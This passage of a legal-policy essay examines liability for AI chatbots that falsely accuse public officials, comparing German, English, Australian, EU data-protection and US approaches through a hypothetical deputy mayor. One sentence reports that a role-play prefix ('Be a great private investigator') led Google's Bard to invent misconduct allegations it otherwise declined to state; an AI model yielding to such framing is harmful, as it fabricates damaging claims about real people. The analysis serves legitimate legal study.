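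The doctor complained the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. A lawyer's warning in September did not change this. On 24 September the regional court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling and prohibited three versions of the false text. The court accepted the doctor's sworn statement as sufficient evidence, and the judges already knew that the prosecution had concerned somebody else.

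The court remarked that Google could easily have checked the answer by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have found the statements false. This is a poor general test because a model can accept a confident objection whether or not it is right, and the convicted professor could have objected to true statements in the same way. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court proposed, would be much safer.

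A Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries four days after the Munich ruling. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained about AI answers that recommended cheaper imitations of its brands. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat these answers as Google's own commercial communication because users would understand them as search information drawn from other websites, and each statement linked to a matching result.

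Grünecker prefer the Berlin approach, arguing that treating every answer as the company's own could encourage companies to restrict answers too much. SKW Schwarz think the two rulings can be reconciled. That seems right, because the Berlin judges were deciding whether Google had used a trademark to sell something, not whether it had made a false statement about somebody. Their reasoning would help a company most where its summary closely follows the linked pages, and much less with the draft about Marsh, which misdescribed an audit of harbour contracts as an investigation of her.

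Other rulings support liability but do not settle the question. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because it found that the summary was not false. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno describes these cases as converging and adds a May 2026 decision by an appeal court in Hamm, based on unfair-competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, whose ruling would carry far more weight than those of the regional courts.

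### What an injunction gives that damages do not

For an official facing an election, an injunction that quickly orders a company to stop making the accusation may be more useful than damages two years later. The Aachen court acted less than four weeks after the doctor learned of the false answer, and the Hamburg court acted about seven weeks after Grok's post. American courts rarely order a speaker to stop before a trial.

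A German claimant can get an injunction without proving fault or financial loss, but must prove fault to get damages. The threat of a penalty for breaching the injunction also gives the company a reason to keep its correction in place. In the Munich case, Google faced a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, payable to the state rather than to the publishers.

Google argued that the publishers no longer needed an injunction because the false summaries had disappeared. The court disagreed, because Google had not signed a promise backed by a penalty and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again. That concern is realistic, since Copilot's false claims about the court reporter Martin Bernklau came back within days of Microsoft's attempt to remove them.

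It is less clear what obeying such an order requires when a chatbot's answers vary. If a repaired chatbot repeats the unproven claim about Marsh once in 10,000 answers and 50,000 people ask about her, about five of them will still receive it. German courts fine a company only if it was at fault for the breach, so a company that had tested thoroughly and reacted quickly might escape a penalty, while one that had only blocked the exact wording probably would not.

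An injunction does not compensate for a lost job or a cancelled contract. Marsh could also seek damages, but she would then need evidence of harm, which slows these cases.

### If Marsh sued in England

If Port Alder were in England, Marsh would sue under the Defamation Act 2013 and the common law. Because the company is probably based abroad, she would have to show that England is clearly the most appropriate place for the case. That should not be difficult for an English official whose voters read the answer in England. She would normally have only one year from publication to sue.

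It would be harder to prove that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation, as the Act requires. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that serious harm depends on the statement's actual effect, not only on how bad the words sound. A judge can infer the effect from the gravity of the accusation, the number of readers and whether they know the claimant.

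Marsh's claim would probably fail if only one voter saw the false answer and did not believe it. But if an AI Overview showed it to 3,000 local people in the month before an election, a judge could infer serious harm without hearing from each of them. The company's records would be the best evidence of how many people saw the answer, so Marsh should ask the company early to preserve them.

The company might argue that it did not publish the chatbot's answer in the legal sense, citing *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009). In that case, the High Court held that Google was not the publisher of the short extracts in its search results, because software produced them without human input. But those extracts reproduced words from other people's pages, whereas a chatbot composes new sentences, and the company chose to offer a product that does so. English courts have not settled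 the point.

If Marsh got past these obstacles, the company would have to prove that the accusation was substantially true, so she would not have to prove that no payment took place. An anonymous post and three copies of it would be nowhere near enough evidence.

The company could also rely on the public-interest defence, which protects even a false statement. It would have to show that the statement was on a matter of public interest, as an official's honesty plainly is, and that it reasonably believed publishing the statement was in the public interest. A newspaper editor can explain why she ran a story and how her reporters checked it, but it is hard to see how a company could have held any belief about publishing a sentence that none of its staff had read. The company might argue that it believed the chatbot as a whole served the public, but the Act requires a belief about publishing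 "the statement complained of". A reasonable belief would be even harder to show once the company had received Marsh's notice and the auditor's report.

Under English law, Marsh would not have to prove actual malice. In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), a case brought by a former Irish prime minister, the House of Lords refused to create a general protection for false statements about politics. Only Marsh could sue, because a public authority such as her town council cannot sue for defamation.

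### If Marsh sued in Australia

Australian judges considered and rejected the American rule. In *Lange v Australian Broadcasting Corporation* (1997), a case brought by a former prime minister of New Zealand, the High Court protected false statements about politics only when the publisher had acted reasonably. The publisher must generally have grounds to believe the statement, take proper steps to check it and, where practicable, ask the person it concerns for a response. The chatbot's company did none of these things before the answer about Marsh appeared.

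Since 2021 most Australian states and territories have also required claimants to show serious harm and offered a public-interest defence close to the English one. As in England, the publisher must prove that a statement is true. Claimants must first send a "concerns notice" identifying the statement, and the publisher then generally has 28 days to offer a correction or other amends. Brian Hood, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a criminal, sent OpenAI such a notice in 2023 but dropped the matter before a court could apply these rules to a chatbot.

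Australian courts have been more willing than the English High Court to treat a search company as a publisher. In *Google v Duffy* (2017), a South Australian appeal court held Google responsible for defamatory extracts that it left in place after a complaint. But in *Google v Defteros* (2022), Australia's highest court held that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by linking to it. An AI Overview that itself states an accusation looks much more like the extracts in *Duffy* than the link in *Defteros*.

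Reforms that began in New South Wales and some other Australian jurisdictions in 2024 protect search engines further, but they define a search result as something that identifies a web page by its title, link, extract or image. An accusation that a chatbot has newly written does not easily fit that definition. Another new defence protects online services that act within seven days of a complaint, but it does not protect the author of the statement. To use this defence, the company would have to argue that it was not the author of its chatbot's answer, even though there may be no other author to identify.

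In 2022 Australia's Federal Court ordered Google to pay A$715,000 to John Barilaro, a former deputy premier of New South Wales, for leaving defamatory YouTube videos about him online after he complained. A comedian made the videos, so the case does not decide who is responsible for AI text. But it shows that the court was willing to hold a technology company liable to a politician without requiring proof of actual malice.

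### Few cases by officials, and one about insults

No elected official outside the United States appears to have won a defamation judgment over a chatbot's false statement. The best-known complaint of 2026 is about abuse rather than a false statement. Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, filed the criminal complaint after Grok posted sexist abuse about her on X at a user's request, according to the summary in the OECD's *Swiss Finance Minister Files Criminal Complaint Over Grok AI-Generated Abuse*.

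Insult is a separate offence in Switzerland, so abuse can be unlawful there even if it states no facts. Checking sources would not prevent such abuse, which makes no claim that a source could support or contradict. Her complaint is therefore little help in deciding who should be held responsible for a false accusation of bribery.

### The right to accurate personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a way to challenge a false answer without suing for defamation. It covers any information, true or false, about an identifiable living person. Companies must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Britain kept very similar rules after it left the EU.

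If Port Alder were in the EU, Marsh could use this law even if she were the only person who had seen the false answer. She would not have to show publication, serious harm or fault. She could ask the company for:

- rectification, meaning that it corrects inaccurate data or completes data that is misleading because something is missing
- erasure, if it has no lawful reason to keep using the data
- restriction, meaning that it stops most uses of the data while it checks a dispute about accuracy

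The company normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months in difficult cases. If it refuses, Marsh can complain to a regulator for free. The regulator can order a correction and, for serious violations, fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. She could also claim compensation in court, but only for damage she can prove.

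These rights do not let officials erase their records. A company can refuse erasure where people need the information for free expression, and an official's recent conviction for taking bribes would usually qualify. The right to rectification would not help the former harbourmaster of Port Alder either, because the report of his conviction is accurate.

In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), a case about ordinary search results, the EU's Court of Justice held that people who want Google to remove a result must show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, but do not need a court judgment first. They have to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find. If regulators applied this to chatbots, Marsh's copy of the audit report should be enough to correct the false claim that auditors were investigating her. The report would be less useful against the unproven claim about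 payments, since the auditor examined only harbour contracts. The Munich approach would help her more with that claim, because it requires the company to prove a damaging claim.

Companies cannot use these rights, so the Munich publishers had to rely on other laws. The same court noted that the EU's AI Act gives people only one remedy beyond those they already have, a complaint to a market regulator.

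### Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint

The leading test of these rights concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who holds no public office. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely described him as a convicted murderer. The answer also gave accurate details about his family and home town, which could have made the invented crime more convincing to people who knew him.

In March 2025 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. Noyb argued that OpenAI had violated the accuracy principle, and that a small notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not cure the violation. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model to stop it producing such results, and pay a fine.

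By then ChatGPT could search the web, and it no longer gave the false answer when asked about him. noyb objected that the model might still contain the false information. Popchanovska and colleagues reviewed the case in 2026 and found no decision on the complaint. The main advantage of this route is that a complaint costs nothing, but the delay weakens that advantage. An official who needs an answer before an election would do better to ask a court for an injunction where one is available.

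In May 2024, a joint task force of European regulators on ChatGPT rejected part of the likely defence in Holmen's case. It said that warning users about errors is useful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle, and that a company cannot excuse a violation by claiming that compliance is technically impossible. These statements guide regulators but do not decide the case.

### Whether a model stores personal data

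If a database wrongly lists a mayor as convicted, an employee can change the entry. The false sentence about Holmen is not stored in any one of a language model's billions of numerical parameters, so it is hard to say what the company must correct.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. Training turns text into fragments of words and records statistical relationships between them. The commissioner did not regard these fragments and relationships as information about a particular person. On this view, Marsh has rights over what a chatbot writes about her, but she cannot demand a change to the model.

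The opposing argument is that the form of storage should not matter if the model reliably outputs the information. A compressed photograph also contains no recognisable face until software opens it. Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word and state facts about well-known people without running a search.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a position between these views. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must assess each model individually. They should treat a model as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to extract personal data from it, whether deliberately or through ordinary questions.

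Asking a model the same question many times would help apply that test to a false accusation. Suppose testers switch off web search and ask a model about Marsh 100 times. If 90 answers repeat the same unproven claim about a dredging company, the model has, for her purposes, retained that claim. If the answers contain 100 different false stories, it is much harder to find anything stored that the AI company could correct. The model is making up each story as it answers, although every answer is still inaccurate personal data.

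The model may have learned the details of Holmen's family and home town from text about him, but it appears to have invented the crime. Deleting what the model had learned about him might therefore remove the accurate details without stopping it from inventing a crime.

### What "rectify" can mean

In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint in Austria on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to some questions only by also blocking other information about the person. Such blocking would have been closer to erasing the person from the product than to correcting a mistake.

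A demanding interpretation of rectification would require the company to change the model's parameters until the model no longer associates the person with the false claim. This would deal with the cause, but current methods for editing models are unreliable, and a regulator could not easily check the result by inspecting the parameters.

Applying the duty to the answers seems more workable. The company could correct them by supplying the audit report whenever someone asks about Marsh, or by preventing the chatbot from making the unproven claim while still allowing it to discuss her. It would then have to show that the correction works by testing it repeatedly in different wordings and languages. A regulator could repeat those tests without deciding whether the model "stores" anything.

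This interpretation protects Marsh less well when other companies use the same model, because correcting one chatbot does not correct their products, and each company may be responsible for its own answers. Regulators therefore have a reason to require the original developer to repair the model where it can, even if they accept corrected answers in the meantime.

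## Which liability rule to adopt

The same false answer about Lena Marsh could cost a company nothing in one country and bring a court order in another. Lawmakers and judges have four main rules to choose from:

- broad immunity, under which the company never pays
- liability after notice, under which it pays only if it lets a specific false statement continue after somebody reports it
- liability for careless design, under which it pays if it left out a reasonable precaution
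- strict liability, under which it pays for every false accusation, however careful it was

### One false conviction under four rules

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a voter that a court convicted Marsh of bribery. Marsh reports the error the next day, and the company blocks that wording. Two weeks later the chatbot rewords the claim, telling a college that she "has a criminal record for corruption". The first answer costs her a $2,000 speaking fee, and the second costs her a teaching post worth $10,000.

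| Rule | First answer ($2,000) | Reworded repeat ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Broad immunity | Marsh bears the loss | Marsh bears the loss |
| After notice | Marsh bears the loss | The company pays if blocking only one sentence was unreasonable |
| Careless design | The company pays if a reasonable check would have caught the claim | The same test applies, but her complaint makes a stricter check reasonable |
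| Strict liability | The company pays | The company pays |

Even when the company has to pay, Marsh gets the money only after a settlement or a judgment, which could take years. Under the second and third rules, the larger sum depends on what the company did after her complaint. A company that had only filtered one exact sentence would find that hard to defend, while a company that had tested many phrasings and missed one would have a much better case.

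American lawmakers could not simply adopt the last two rules for officials. The Supreme Court requires officials to prove actual malice, and even for private plaintiffs it forbids liability without fault when the subject is of public concern. Officials could not avoid the actual malice requirement by suing for something other than defamation. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Court applied it to a public figure's claim for emotional distress. Liability after notice is the only one of the three rules that fits current constitutional law, because a company that has confirmed an error knows the statement is false.

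### Broad immunity

The best case for immunity is that lawsuits are expensive even for companies that win them. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy), part of a 2023 draft, the law professor Eugene Volokh warns that juries may wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible. AI companies might then be unable to buy liability insurance. The richest could cover their own losses, but new competitors could not. Volokh takes this seriously but points out that makers of other products face the same risk, and the law generally still lets injured people sue them.

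Another argument is that people use a chatbot's answer only as a first step in their research. The Volokh Conspiracy replies that many users will stop there, especially when they have little at stake, even if the person accused has a great deal at stake. One example is a voter who is mildly curious about a deputy mayor.

A company immune from liability would still fix errors that embarrassed it or drove users away, but it would have little reason to fix an error about an official in a small town. Immunity would keep more true reporting available than any other liability rule, but it would also keep more false accusations available.

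Henderson and colleagues point out that if immunity depends on who wrote the words, a company might keep Section 230 protection by copying a harmful page word for word and lose it by having its model write something better. They suggest using a less well-known part of the statute, which protects good-faith removal of objectionable material, so that trying to remove false speech would not increase a company's liability. They acknowledge that courts may not extend this protection to text the company wrote itself.

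### Liability after notice

Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, proposes notice-and-blocking. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* explains how it would work. Someone tells the company about a specific falsehood and points to evidence, such as the absence of any court record. The company adds the false assertion to a table, and software checks each new answer against the table before the user sees it.

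If the company does nothing and the chatbot repeats the claim, the company is acting knowingly or recklessly, so even an official could win. Volokh compares this to a bookshop, which can be liable for a libellous book once somebody tells it what the book contains. He also relies on a 1989 Supreme Court case in which a newspaper had not listened to tapes that might have disproved its story. The Court held that purposely avoiding the truth could amount to actual malice.

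The proposal goes somewhat beyond settled law. Volokh (2021) noted in *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* that courts had not decided whether a publisher must remove its own online statement after learning it is false.

Volokh limits the duty when the facts are in dispute. If a chatbot accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the official denies it, he is inclined to think the company should not have to investigate. This limit would protect a company whose chatbot reports a newspaper's findings about a real bribe, but not one whose chatbot falsely claims that a court convicted Marsh, because no source supports that claim.

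The rule rewards companies for reading their complaints, but it does little about the first false answer. If a chatbot falsely accuses 100 officials and only ten find out, the other 90 can't send a notice. The rule also makes deletion the safer choice, because a company may have to pay an official if it wrongly keeps an accusation but owes voters nothing if it wrongly deletes a true one. Henderson and colleagues warn that people have abused similar notice systems in copyright, and want safeguards against the use of unsupported defamation claims to remove true statements.

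### Liability for careless design

A liability rule based on how AI systems are designed gives companies a reason to prevent the first false answer. Henderson and colleagues argue that courts should not consider state of mind when an AI system produces the statement, because the system has none. They would hold the company liable only if it had not used standard practices for reducing false speech. Companies that followed an agreed set of best practices would have a safe harbour from liability.

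Critics consider the existing rules perverse because a company can avoid knowing that its model's output is false by not investigating it. But there is a serious constitutional objection to changing the rules. Volokh argues that AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as the *New York Times*, partly because readers benefit from it. If he is right, the Supreme Court would have to remove the actual-malice requirement for officials, because Congress cannot do so by statute.

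*Law Proofing the Future*, which builds on Volokh's work, argues that no new statute is needed. Defamation has never required a human author. In one Georgia case, a telephone company was liable for a directory that printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". On this view, an AI company is liable if a defective design caused the false statement, or if the company learned of the statement and kept publishing it despite having a chance to correct it.

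According to the article, laws written for a new technology often become outdated and favour established companies, which help write them. For example, Minnesota once required licensed lift attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people. A 2023 statute listing approved safeguards against hallucination would probably look just as odd by now.

But existing law is less suited to officials' claims than the article suggests. The article treats negligence as the minimum fault a plaintiff usually has to prove, whereas Marsh would have to prove actual malice, so showing a defective design would not be enough. Judges also develop rules slowly, one case at a time, and few small-town officials can afford to sue.

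Careless-design liability could also make a company cautious about true statements. Volokh argues that a newspaper reporter knows when a story concerns an official and can rely on the more protective rule, but an AI system may not be able to tell. The company might therefore soften answers about everyone. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2023 because a system with web search can often check whether someone holds office, though it may still fail for an official such as a deputy mayor.

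### Strict liability

The argument for strict liability is mainly about fairness. The company chose to sell the chatbot and earns money from it, while Marsh did nothing to cause the false answer. Under strict liability, she would not need internal documents to show what engineers knew, and the company could spread the cost across its users or insure against it. *Law Proofing the Future* notes that defamation law originally imposed strict liability.

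It could still leave voters worse off. Suppose a chatbot earns $20,000 a year from questions about officials, and its false accusations do $90,000 of harm. A source check would cost $10,000 and cut the harm to $30,000.

Under the careless-design rule, a court would expect the company to run the check, because it prevents $60,000 of harm for $10,000. The company would still earn $10,000, so it would keep answering. Under strict liability, it would pay for both the check and the remaining harm, lose $20,000, and stop answering, which would prevent the last $30,000 of harm. But if the true answers were worth $200,000 to the town because voters used them to remove corrupt officials, the town would lose far more than it gained. The company ignores that benefit because nobody pays it for better local government. With revenue of $60,000, it would keep answering and compensate the people it harmed,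 so strict liability does the most damage where answers earn little.

A company could also let its chatbot keep answering but say only good things about people. Henderson and colleagues point out that this is much easier than being accurate. In 2023, models could already classify the tone of a text with more than 97% accuracy on a popular benchmark, while checking facts remained an open problem. Such a chatbot would never falsely accuse Marsh, but it would also leave out the former harbourmaster's real conviction for theft.

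### What counts as a reasonable precaution

Volokh, Henderson and colleagues, and *Law Proofing the Future* all accept some liability for careless design, but they would measure care differently.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* suggests safeguards that a company could have added, such as removing quotation marks if its model often invents quotations and rechecking any answer that appears to accuse someone. When Volokh asked ChatGPT for law professors with criminal convictions, the answer included a false claim that one had faced plagiarism allegations. ChatGPT withdrew the claim when he asked for more detail, so an automatic second question might have caught the error before he saw it. Volokh also thinks it matters whether a company considered the risk at all. OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 covered many kinds of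 harmful output but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation.

Henderson and colleagues refer instead to standard practices, which leading companies largely set. The test in *Law Proofing the Future* is whether a better design was available, so Marsh could win by showing that the company could feasibly have compared claimed convictions with court records, even if none of its competitors did. The second test seems better. According to the article, a treatise on lifts similarly treated industry custom as relevant but not decisive more than a century ago.

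A safe harbour could still give smaller companies some certainty if it depended on results rather than on using a list of techniques. A company might qualify by having outsiders measure how often its system makes false accusations, including about small-town officials. The test would also have to count wrongful denials and refusals, and word its questions in different ways. Henderson and colleagues found that Google's Bard declined to say what one of the researchers had been accused of, but invented false allegations of academic misconduct when the question began "Be a great private investigator".

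### Whether blocking is affordable

Volokh thinks a company that can build a model able to pass the bar exam can probably also detect a repeated claim about a named person, and he would make the company prove that it can't. Henderson and colleagues are more doubtful about notice systems, because a chatbot writes each answer afresh and there may be nothing to take down. They think such systems make more sense when the false result persists.

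Volokh has the better argument about detection. A filter only has to recognise that a new sentence makes the same claim, not find a stored sentence, and current models can usually do that. The filter would miss some translations and indirect references, so the duty should be to take reasonable steps and retest.

Reviewing complaints costs more than running the filter. If each review cost $50, reviewing the 76,626 correction requests OpenAI received in 2024 would cost about $3.8 million. A leading company can afford that, but a small one might not be able to handle even a few hundred difficult disputes. The law could let small companies suspend answers about a person while they investigate a complaint, as long as they set a time limit.

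The best rule for officials seems to be that a company must correct a reported falsehood even if no one was at fault, and pay damages if it unreasonably fails to do so. Under this rule, Marsh would recover the $10,000 if the company had blocked only one exact sentence, but would not recover the first $2,000. Private people should also be able to recover damages for careless design, since they already usually have to prove only negligence.

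### What Congress is considering

Congress does not appear to have passed any of the main proposals, some of which would end Section 230 altogether. Ten senators from both parties introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in December 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. A California State Assembly analysis describes a pending bipartisan proposal to phase the statute out over two years. Legisletter's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* describes a House bill that would end the statute on 31 December 2026, and Representative Patronis's bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would repeal it immediately. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

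Repealing Section 230 would probably change little for an accusation that a model invents, since the law may not cover it anyway. Repeal would matter more to the forum that hosts the anonymous post about Marsh. Without immunity, the forum might delete every complaint about an official, including the true ones.

A narrower approach would exclude AI-generated content from the statute. Free Speech Coalition's *Deepfake Liability Act* describes a House bill introduced in December 2025 that would do this. According to testimony published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the existing wording already excludes chatbot output, but Congress should say so before lower courts decide otherwise. An explicit exclusion seems preferable to repeal because it would settle whether the statute covers AI-generated content without exposing forums to new claims.

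Other proposals would create new duties. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue for harms including "financial or reputational injury". A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design, and the claimant would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The bill would also impose strict liability for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous", but one false sentence would not necessarily meet that description. Companies could not use their terms of service to remove these rights. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

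It is unclear how much the bill would help Marsh. Its findings describe a framework that works "without implicating expressive speech", and a company would argue that a chatbot's answer is expressive speech. Even if the bill covered the answer, it could not override the constitutional requirement of actual malice.

Senator Blackburn has circulated a broader draft, the Trump America AI Act. It would repeal Section 230 after two years, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says developers and deployers would also have a duty to prevent foreseeable harm.

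The newest proposals focus on dangers other than false accusations. The Hawley–Murphy bill concerns hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A draft from Representative Lori Trahan deals with harm caused by agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) describes separate talks on making companies responsible for safe design, but a false accusation against a deputy mayor might not count as a major risk.

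### Why Europe's new product rules do not fill the gap

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) imposes strict liability for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally, but not for harm to reputation.

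Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so Marsh might try to claim if a false answer caused diagnosed depression. Another obstacle would be the directive's introductory text, which states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice similarly held under the old rules that wrong health advice in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company would argue that a chatbot's false sentence is also information, while Marsh would argue that the defect lies in the software that wrote it.

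The directive leaves other national rights to compensation in place, so she could still seek compensation under defamation and data-protection law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Officials who have power over the company

Public officials are unusually exposed to false accusations, but they also have more power than most people to suppress true ones. A mayor may control a contract that an AI company wants, and a senator can summon its chief executive or write the law that governs it. Blackburn, whom Google's Gemma had falsely accused, co-sponsored the Sunset Section 230 Act. Her complaint was justified, and nothing suggests that she used the bill to obtain a correction. But a company has a reason to agree with someone that powerful even when the complaint is wrong.

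Companies should require the same evidence from a senator as from anyone else, and publish a record of officials' requests and their outcomes without repeating the false claims. Lawmakers could penalize knowingly false notices, as American copyright law already does. The penalty should not apply to honest mistakes, since officials without a lawyer may misunderstand what they need to prove.

The American constitution also bars officials from coercing private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on their behalf, as the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). In that case, a New York regulator had allegedly pressured insurers to stop doing business with a gun-rights group. An official may ask a chatbot's maker to correct an error, but may not threaten the company's permits if it refuses. Such threats are hard to prove when the company quietly complies.

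### What laws against abusive suits can do

Some people sue critics mainly to exhaust them with legal costs. Lawyers call these suits SLAPPs, short for strategic lawsuits against public participation, and most American states have laws against them. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the suit concerns protected speech on a public issue. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, and the court generally stops discovery until it rules. A defendant who succeeds can recover legal fees.

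Suppose the former harbourmaster sued a small AI company because its chatbot accurately reported his conviction. If the law let defendants end such cases early and recover their costs, the company could do so by producing the court record. Without such a law, it might delete the true answer because deletion costs less than a defence.

The same procedure could block a good claim by Marsh. To show actual malice, she needs the company's records of what employees did with her notice, but discovery has stopped. California judges can allow limited discovery for good cause, and they should do so when an official shows that she reported a specific falsehood and that the chatbot repeated it. There is no general federal law of this kind, and federal courts disagree about how far the state laws apply in their cases.

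The EU adopted a directive against abusive suits in 2024, and member states had until May 2026 to put it into national law. It lets judges in civil cases with a cross-border element dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early and make abusive claimants pay the costs. An AI company may not be able to rely on it to defend a chatbot's answer. The directive protects people and organisations exercising their freedom of expression, and the Munich court gave Google's interest in that freedom less weight when an algorithm had produced the opinion.

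These laws apply only after somebody sues, so they don't help when an official gets a true answer removed just by sending a threatening letter.
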